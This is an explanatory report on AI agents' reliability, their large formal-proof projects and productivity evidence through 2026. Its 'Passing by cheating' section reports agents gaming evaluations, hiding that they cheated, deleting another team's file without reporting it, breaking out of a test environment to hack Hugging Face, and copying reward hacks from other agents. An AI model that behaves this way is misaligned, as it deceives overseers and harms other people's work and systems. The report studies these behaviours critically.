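These step counts are for models from 2025, and the task is artificial. An agent with a code interpreter would add the numbers with one short program. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. However, they also report self-conditioning in household games, online shopping tasks and GAIA.

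Work from 2026 suggests that accuracy per step still depends on a task's length, even when models reason. Zhao found that reasoning models were less accurate on longer tasks, even when the calculations didn't depend on one another. Zhao also cites Li and colleagues (2026), who found that combining independent subtasks made a model less accurate on each. Li and colleagues think that models have an implicit reasoning budget, so each part of a larger task gets less of it.

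### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that completes half of its tasks could be completing the same half every time, or any task half of the time. Two measures distinguish these cases. Suppose the agent solves task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ on each attempt. Then

- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*.
- **pass^k** is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, the average over tasks of *p*ᵢ^*k*.

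The pass^k measure comes from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests such as refunds and changed bookings. The table shows three agents, each with an average success rate of 50%.

| Agent | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Solves every task half the time | 94% | 6% |
| Always solves a third, never solves a third, solves the rest half the time | 65% | 35% |
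| Always solves half, never solves half | 50% | 50% |

The middle row resembles GPT-5 on METR's tasks near its horizon.

The right measure depends on whether anyone can check the result. A programmer with good tests can run an agent four times and keep an attempt that passes, so pass@4 is close to her actual success rate. A shop can't do the same with refunds, because each one it issues goes to a customer. If four customers have the same problem, pass^4 is the chance that the agent treats all of them correctly.

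Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Besides measuring repeated success, they made tools fail at random in about a fifth of cases, changed the format of the data and counted how often agents broke rules. Surprisingly, many models coped better with the failing tools and changed formats than with reworded instructions. On repeated runs, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order.

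Recent models broke fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The researchers dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them, so the customer-service results come from only 26 tasks.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a problem. Their formula may also contribute, because it gives an agent that always fails a task a perfect consistency score of 1. If a better model solves the same task three times out of five, the score drops to 0.04. Some of the apparent stagnation could therefore come from tasks that agents used to always fail and now sometimes solve, which most users would call progress. Pass^k avoids this problem because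 it rises only when an agent succeeds more often at a task.

The gap between occasional and dependable success still matters. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful to someone who reviews its work, but may be unacceptable if nobody does. They suspect this is why coding assistants have spread despite imperfect reliability. By comparison, US aviation regulators aim for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

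### Passing by cheating

Even an agent that passes every time may have cheated. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges and audited every run for cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the answer from the testing software. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but 26.1% counting only passes without cheating. For some models, the first rate was up to five times the second.

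The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some challenges by cheating. Four models cheated more under anti-cheating instructions than without them. Each model attempted each challenge only once per prompt, so the results for individual models are imprecise.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found lower rates of cheating in its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026. According to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and models did not always disclose the cheating when asked. AISI used another model to detect cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases.

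The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a comparison of newer models by the AI security company Gray Swan, appeared in December. It reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. A test that checked only the free space would have passed this run.

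The table gives some of the rates. The rates for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
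| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The range suggests that agents can become more capable without cheating often, since some of the strongest models cheat least. But the rates apply to these scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private so that developers can't train on them. AISI found cheating in 12.6% of runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but its test differs too much from Gray Swan's to tell how much of the drop to about 1% is real improvement.

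Cheating can also cause harm beyond a false score. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

Small rates of cheating add up in the way LeCun described. If an agent cheats on 0.8% of tasks, independently each time, there is a 55% chance that it will cheat at least once in 100 tasks. Independence is a poor assumption when agents work together, such as when a company has several agents check one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Labelling a cheat as rejected did not stop most agents from copying it. After seeing an accepted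 cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work.

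## What large projects have agents carried out?

In August 2026, agents completed a proof made of 29,511 theorems. This would have been practically impossible if every error were fatal, as in LeCun's formula. If each theorem had a 0.1% chance of containing an unnoticed error, the whole proof would be correct about once in seven trillion attempts. But software checked every theorem, so after an error the agents usually had to retry only one theorem instead of the whole proof.

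### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalizing such a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a program can check every step. The rewritten proof must include the steps that mathematicians usually skip because experts would find them obvious. A project at Imperial College London, led by Kevin Buzzard, has funding until 2029 to work on formalizing the theorem, and its goal for that period was less than a full proof.

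Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how agents formalized a proof of the theorem between 7 and 17 August 2026. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal, occasionally commented on priorities and offered encouragement. They wrote none of the mathematics. But the agents followed a known, simplified version of Wiles's proof, built on Lean's main library, Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from two earlier human projects.

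Dozens of agents, running a research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, divided the theorem into smaller statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. The resulting proof is about 13 million lines long.

The agents' first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, they soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after the company moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng designed with collaborators at Columbia University.

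Prove2Me keeps a graph of statements. Suppose an agent shows that theorem T follows from lemmas A and B. Lean can check this argument immediately, assuming A and B, and the platform lists A and B as open. Other agents can prove them or split them further without reading the proof of T. Once every lemma below T has a proof, the platform marks T as proved. On the eleventh evening, an agent proved the last open statement, and within seconds the platform had marked the statements that depended on it as proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

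Checking each proof separately can miss circular reasoning. If the proof of lemma A relied on lemma B and the proof of B relied on A, Lean would accept both, but the agents would have proved neither. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single Lean project. That build fails if the final theorem depends on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms or if any placeholder for an unfinished proof remains. An independently written checker also accepted every step of the reasoning, and another tool confirmed that the agents had proved the intended theorem.

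A model could not have done this in a single answer. The agents wrote about six billion tokens, enough to fill a million-token context window 6,000 times. Even at ten tokens a line, the finished proof alone would fill it 130 times. A model writing a single answer would also get no feedback from Lean. In terms of the repair formula in the previous section, Lean catches practically every faulty step, although the agents still have to find a correct one.

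The graph also seems to have been necessary. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory where Peng and others built Prove2Me, says the platform made the proof possible. The earlier failures are consistent with this claim, although they were not a controlled comparison.

Lean rejects faulty proofs, but it doesn't detect when the statement an agent is trying to prove is false. Agents could waste days on a false statement, so other agents usually checked each statement before anyone tried to prove it. These checks were imperfect. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. Two days earlier, agents had found a false statement at about 10 am, corrected it, and proved the whole branch of the argument by 1 pm.

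The agents were poor at predicting their own progress. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish one major theorem, but they finished it that evening. They were more careful about reporting success. When a person asked whether the whole theorem was now formalized, an agent answered that it was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". AutoGPT, by contrast, had invented test users. Anthropic published only selected excerpts, so that one answer doesn't show how these agents usually behave.

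The proof is correct but awkward to reuse. About two weeks later, Anthropic asked Claude to compare the proof with the human project. Claude reported that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files duplicated material elsewhere in the project, and that moving to a newer version of Lean had required changes to 26% of those files. The agents had also proved the famous intermediate theorems only in the special cases they needed.

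According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard thinks we learn a great deal about formalization from the result but nothing about mathematics. That seems right, since mathematicians already knew the theorem was true. Anthropic makes the same distinction, contrasting this project with AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics.

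### The classification of finite simple groups

Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, took on a much longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and reversed, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the basic units from which all finite groups are built, a little like prime numbers in multiplication. The theorem lists all of them. About 100 mathematicians proved it over several decades, in roughly 15,000 pages.

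Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. People had a larger part in this project than in Anthropic's. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) describes the division of labour. The company started with a plan of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. Agents claimed tasks, split them up, searched for existing results, wrote proofs and reviewed them. Mathematicians dealt with the main obstacles, and engineers kept the system running. About 1.2 million of the lines came from an earlier formalization project.

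Early on, agents asked to prove B would often prove "if A, then B" instead. Lean accepted these proofs because the reasoning was valid, but nobody had proved A. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that rested on such assumptions. This resembles the coding agent that passes a weak test, except that here the fault was in the statement, not the checking.

On 13 October, the project almost stopped. Dozens of agents kept writing proofs, but the team completed only one of its planned tasks that day. The remaining problems were too large, and the agents couldn't tell how much of each one they had solved. People at Axiom had to notice the stall and change the method. They divided the problems into smaller tasks and required agents to explain how the pieces would combine to give the original result.

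The published proof also contained mistakes. Most were misprints or missing conditions, but Axiom separately counted 34 serious departures from the literature. The largest concerned a 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on. The argument assumed that a certain operation on a family of groups always leads back to the same family, and an agent found a case where it doesn't.

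The theorem was still true, but it needed a different proof. Axiom consulted two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and the key idea came from a theory Solomon proposed in 1976. The agents then developed and formalized a new result in group theory that filled the gap. After the project ended, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter argument that didn't need this result.

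The agents therefore did more than translate a finished proof, but they had expert help at the hardest point. The proof checker also required them to justify a step that had stood in the literature for almost 40 years.

Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean checked every logical step of the final proof. Readers still have to check that the definitions describe the groups mathematicians have in mind, because Lean can't. The equivalent check is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, since its statement involves only whole numbers and powers. The classification requires definitions of sixteen infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, so readers have much more to inspect.

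### Software and a simulated network

Agents have also finished large projects outside mathematics. In Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini describes having 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can execute, from scratch. The work took roughly 2,000 sessions, according to Anthropic. The compiler can compile the core of the Linux operating system, which is a demanding test, but it may still handle other programs incorrectly.

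In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. One example in their announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, is a library for RISC-V processors. The proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, including inputs nobody has tested. It doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of fault.

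Experts needed 20 person-years to verify the seL4 operating system kernel. The comparison is loose because the properties and the programs differ. A model might be able to write a short proof of this kind in one answer, but nobody would know whether to trust it without the checker.

The UK's AISI tested whether agents could take control of a simulated company network. AISI had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

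The task was easier than a real attack because the models ran with their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol still never succeeded, so tools and a loop were not enough without a sufficiently capable model. The agent also could not have completed the task in a single answer, because it had to find out what was on the network as it went.

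### Do more agents help?

In November, Anthropic repeated the Fermat proof with a much larger team. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. One agent led the other 999. They had ordinary programming tools, Lean and a shared database where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. They used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long.

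Factors other than the size of the team also contributed to this. The agents ran a newer model, an early version of Fable 5.2, and were given a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the approach, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas that the first team had proved. The better model and these materials probably explain the drop in tokens, since adding agents doesn't by itself reduce the amount of work.

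The larger team was about nine times as fast, with probably more than ten times as many agents. A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, explains why large teams can have diminishing returns. If a share *q* of a job can be divided among *N* workers and the rest has to be done in order, the job is at most

1 / ((1 − *q*) + *q*/*N*)

times as fast as with one worker. If 90% of the job can be divided, 50 agents make it 8.5 times as fast and 1,000 agents make it 9.9 times as fast. The formula also leaves out the time that agents spend coordinating.

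Mathematical proofs are unusually easy to divide into separate tasks, because an agent can use a lemma's statement before anyone has proved it. The theorems in the Fermat proof depend on one another logically, but agents didn't have to prove them in that order. Most work is harder to divide. For example, an engineer can't test a repair until someone has made it.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, all with the same tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, where agents can examine different parts of a question at once, a team with a central coordinator did about 80% better than a single agent. On a planning test in which each step changes what is possible next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Messages between agents use tokens that a single agent could have used to work on the problem.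 Teams also helped less, or made results worse, when a single agent already did fairly well. The models are from 2025, so the point at which a team stops helping may have changed, but teams should still help more with work that can be divided than with work that must be done in sequence.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result. They struggle when they must work as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Both Fermat teams avoided much of this difficulty. Prove2Me split the work into separate statements, each with a definite result, and the later team had a leader.

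A team can also be less careful than a single agent. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied software and consulting tasks and traced much of the safety gap between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help. Teams did better when one agent was named safety lead or when a coordinator published a safety specification.

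Lean limits the damage from this kind of neglect because it checks every proof, even if no agent does. A consulting report has no such automatic check, so if every agent assumes another has checked the figures, a wrong number can reach the client.

### Are these fair examples?

A sceptic can object that these projects suit agents unusually well, because software can check the results and people had stated the goals precisely, and that companies publicise the projects that succeed. Anthropic's own advice supports the first two points, since it recommends long autonomous runs for well-scoped work with clear success criteria. METR's November results showed that agents do much worse on tasks that require judgment, and success at a formal proof doesn't show that they can do those tasks well.

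The objection about precise goals is only partly right. In the Fermat project, people stated one theorem, and the agents had to work out nearly all of the other 29,510 statements. Many of the difficulties arose in that work, including the false lemmas and Axiom's hidden assumptions. But the agents knew exactly what the final result had to be and had a published argument to follow, and they would have neither if a company asked them for a better product.

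Selection bias is harder to assess, because nobody outside the companies knows how many large projects agents have started and abandoned. Anthropic did disclose its failed attempts at the Fermat proof, and mathematicians had wanted that formalization for about two decades, so it wasn't an obscure target picked after seeing what the agents could do. Axiom followed the classification nine days later with a second large project. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents some 16 million lines covering an algebraic geometry reference work of about 7,500 pages. Several successes of this size within three months are unlikely to be flukes, at least in formal mathematics.

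Selective reporting is less of a concern with AISI's network test, because an outside body set the task and reported all completed runs, including an earlier model's failures. But the test measures success on only one network. None of these projects gives a success rate for large jobs in general. To measure that, someone would have to choose a varied set of jobs in advance and report every result.

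## Do agents get more done in ordinary work?

In 2025, METR tested whether AI speeds up everyday programming. Sixteen experienced developers listed jobs they needed to do on their own projects, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each job. They expected AI to save them time and afterwards believed that it had, but the jobs took 19% longer when they could use it.

The trial tested claim (c), that a system gets more useful work done in practice. It used models that are now old. Later evidence points to real gains, but they have become harder to measure and are much smaller than the benchmark scores would suggest.

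### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large, with an average of 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for new contributions. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI.

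If the coin flip allowed AI, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developer submitted each finished job as a pull request, a proposed change that another developer usually reviews. The recorded time included making any changes the reviewer asked for.

The researchers estimated the effect of AI as

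*S* = (expected time with AI allowed) / (expected time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (*S* = +19%), so a job that would take an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it allowed. The developers had forecast about 46 minutes for such a job, and after the study they estimated about 48. Experts in economics and machine learning who saw a description of the study predicted about 37.

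The developers were fairly good at predicting which jobs would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI. This is a reason to be careful with surveys in which workers estimate how much time AI saves them.

The researchers considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that it could help them little. The projects were large and complex, and the models lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The models were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Inexperience with the tools seems a less likely cause, because developers who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount.

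The sixteen programmers in the study were not typical, because they worked on code they knew very well. Earlier experiments on artificial tasks found that AI saved time, and Becker and colleagues say their result is consistent with large savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February (METR, 2026). In the table, a negative number means the work took less time with AI.

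| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025: 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025: 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR also considers the later estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks in case the coin flip required them to work without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

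Suppose this developer has one such task and nine others that take an hour with or without AI. AI would cut the total from 29 hours to 11, a saving of 62%. If the developer left out the long task, the trial would find no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and did unrelated work while they waited, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken.

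METR thinks that developers probably worked faster with AI by early 2026, and that its estimates understate the gain. This is plausible, since the missing tasks were the ones where developers expected AI to help most. But this reasoning relies partly on the developers' expectations, which had been badly wrong in the first trial. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the change.

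In November, METR tried a design that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI and the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, and the task suits agents because a program's running time is easy to measure. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot shows how much a better model helped but not how much AI helps overall.

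### The Codex repository

Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the public code of OpenAI's Codex, focusing on 41 core contributors. Three AI models estimated how long each accepted pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Epoch took the median estimate for each pull request and added up the estimated hours for each contributor's work each day.

| Quarter | Days of work by contributors | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
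|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, second (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| 2025, third | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 2025, fourth | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| 2026, first | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| 2026, second (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

By the second quarter of 2026, about one day in twelve contained more work than an unaided engineer could do in 24 hours. The share a year earlier was 2.0%, but that represents only two days, so the low shares in late 2025 are a better baseline. Nearly all of the increase came in 2026. This fits Willison's impression in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 had passed a threshold that put many harder coding problems within reach.

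The estimates are rough. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch also treats them as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less. Suppose an agent writes a testing tool that would take an engineer 30 hours by hand. If she would otherwise have written a simpler script in two hours, she has saved two hours and gained a better tool, which may not be worth the other 28 hours. The people who build Codex are also unlikely to be typical Codex users.

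### Code that passes its tests

The maintainers responsible for a project's code can reject a change that works. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, a March 2026 note linked from METR's *Progress Report* (2026), found that maintainers would reject many of the patches that benchmarks count as successes. Becker and colleagues had seen signs of the same problem a year earlier. Agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change for projects in the trial, but they typically left out documentation and important tests or broke the project's style rules.

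A score of 97% on SWE-bench Verified therefore doesn't mean that a project could accept 97% of the patches. Both findings are about models older than the one that scored 97%, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with the latest agents.

Someone also has to review the extra code, often a colleague of the person who saved time writing it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output. Measuring only the person who uses the agent may therefore overstate the benefit to the team, though the data don't prove that AI caused the increases.

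### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on a much wider range of paid work. According to Epoch AI's page *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. They represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 per project. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The "automation rate" is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good.

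The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results up to July 2026. The last three figures come from Anthropic's comparisons in November, which Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff*.

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
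| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

In about a year, the best result rose from six projects to roughly 99. Some of that increase came from better harnesses. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety let agents operate desktop programs for design, video and audio. It also added a second agent to criticise each piece of work as a demanding client would, because the first agent usually overrated its own work.

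Human evaluators are expensive, so the center built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate human evaluators found. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to build a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and produce a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude. A judge can only notice this by opening the 3D model in the right program and inspecting it, which AI judges often fail to do.

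The index also shows a limit of METR's time horizons, because agents were no less likely to succeed on its projects when the work had taken a professional longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

Even a fairly high automation rate may not save a client money. Fable 5's budget for model use was $150 per project. If every project had used the full budget, the 240 projects would have cost $36,000 and produced 38 acceptable results, at about $950 each. That is more than the average professional's fee, and the client would still have to find out which 38 were acceptable. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same spending would come to about $360 per acceptable result. The rise from 16% to 41% may therefore matter more commercially than the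 larger relative rise from 2.5% to 16%. Actual costs were lower than these estimates because the center set the budget so that most runs would finish within it.

The tasks in this benchmark and two similar ones are well defined and relatively self-contained, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, so an automation rate of 41% doesn't mean that agents can do 41% of jobs. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these tasks to go along with real usefulness, but say that even high scores would not imply that agents could take over whole professions.

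Epoch AI has tested agents on less self-contained work, using tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The agents had to gather context as an employee would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a detailed list of criteria. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The two results are compatible because a report that meets two-thirds of the criteria may still be unusable.

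### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates how well the company's agents do on tasks from its own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. The table shows the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
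|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

OpenAI measured its own product using its own staff and method, and no outsider has repeated the measurement. It cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The agents may have improved less than the doubled rate suggests if researchers learned which tasks agents do well, or more if researchers began giving them more ambitious tasks.

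The trend is uncertain, but agents completed a little under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. This suggests a 50% time horizon of around two or three hours on OpenAI's everyday research, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks. Some of the gap comes from OpenAI's requirement that nobody intervene, because an agent that needs one correction fails that requirement but can still save hours.

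OpenAI's researchers value the agents. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. Asked a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. But usage measures spending rather than output, and METR's first trial showed that people can value a tool highly while misjudging its effect on their work.

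### Adoption and profits

Businesses are using agents much more than they did a year ago. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, finds that the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The researchers were employed or paid by OpenAI, which makes Codex. Growth was fastest outside software development. The share of individual users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Almost everyone at OpenAI used Codex, while use at other organisations was lower and more uneven.

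The financial results are less impressive. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. The question covers all AI, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of agents. It also counts small and large effects the same, so the companies already in the 37% could be gaining more each year without changing that share.

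Orrell (2026), in *The Daily Scrape*, summarises a survey of executives in which 78% of firms used AI. The executives estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker over the past three years. By that estimate, output per worker is only about 0.6% higher than it would have been without AI. They expected AI to add 0.6 points a year over the next three years. The newsletter also reports an analysis by Apollo, an investment company, which found that revenue per worker had risen at the seven largest US technology companies but stayed flat at the other 493 firms in the S&P 500.

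Estimates of adoption vary. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* puts it at 88% of enterprises, while Orrell's newsletter cites a World Bank figure of 42.7% of US firms. Such surveys can count both a firm where a few employees use a chatbot and one that has handed a whole process to agents as adopters.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses 12 indicators to look for AI's effects on the wider economy. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence that AI was transforming it.

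Gartner predicted in 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. This is a forecast with more than a year left to run, rather than a count of failed projects. Even if it comes true, many of the cancelled projects may be workflows marketed as agents. Companies also cancel many experiments with new software, so some would consider keeping nearly 60% of these projects a success.

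### Why the gains are smaller than the abilities

Checking is one cost that benchmarks usually leave out. Suppose a task takes *h* minutes by hand, and it takes *c* minutes to instruct an agent and check its work. The agent succeeds with probability *p*, and if it fails, the person does the task by hand. The expected time with the agent is

*c* + (1 − *p*)*h*

If a developer has to make a change by hand whenever the agent fails, using the agent saves time on average only if its success rate is higher than the time spent instructing and checking it divided by the time the change would take by hand. If instructing and checking take 15 minutes, a developer who could make the change in 20 minutes saves time only if the agent succeeds more than 75% of the time. For a newcomer who would need two hours, the threshold is 12.5%.

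This helps explain why METR's experts lost time, and why they slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. It also suggests why the effect could reverse within a year. An agent whose success rate rises from 60% to 90% goes from wasting the expert's time to saving it. The formula overstates the benefit of agents, though, because it assumes the check catches every mistake. Automatic tests make *c* small, which is one reason programming and formal proofs have benefited first.

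A second explanation is missing context. Developers in METR's trial said the AI didn't use important unwritten knowledge about their projects. A freelance brief has to contain most of what a stranger needs, whereas a manager can leave a lot unsaid with an employee of five years. Someone can write this knowledge down for an agent, but that takes time, and people often don't realize they need to explain something until the agent gets it wrong.

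The third is that organisations change slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will do more to set the pace of its effects. If writing code takes up a quarter of the time between an idea and a finished product, an agent that writes it instantly shortens the whole process by only a quarter. The rest of the time goes on deciding what to build, reviewing it and getting it approved, and a company has to reorganise that work before it can benefit further. The growth in review time in Faros's data looks like an early case of this.

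We can't tell from the business surveys which of these explanations is right. Profits would also stay flat if agents weren't good enough for most of the work, as the low automation rates of early 2026 suggest. They could stay flat even if agents were very useful, because competition could force companies to pass the savings on to customers. Slow organisational change can't be the whole explanation, because agents also fall short on tests that involve no reorganisation. They fail most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index and don't meet the employee standard in Epoch's tests.

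### Two sceptical predictions

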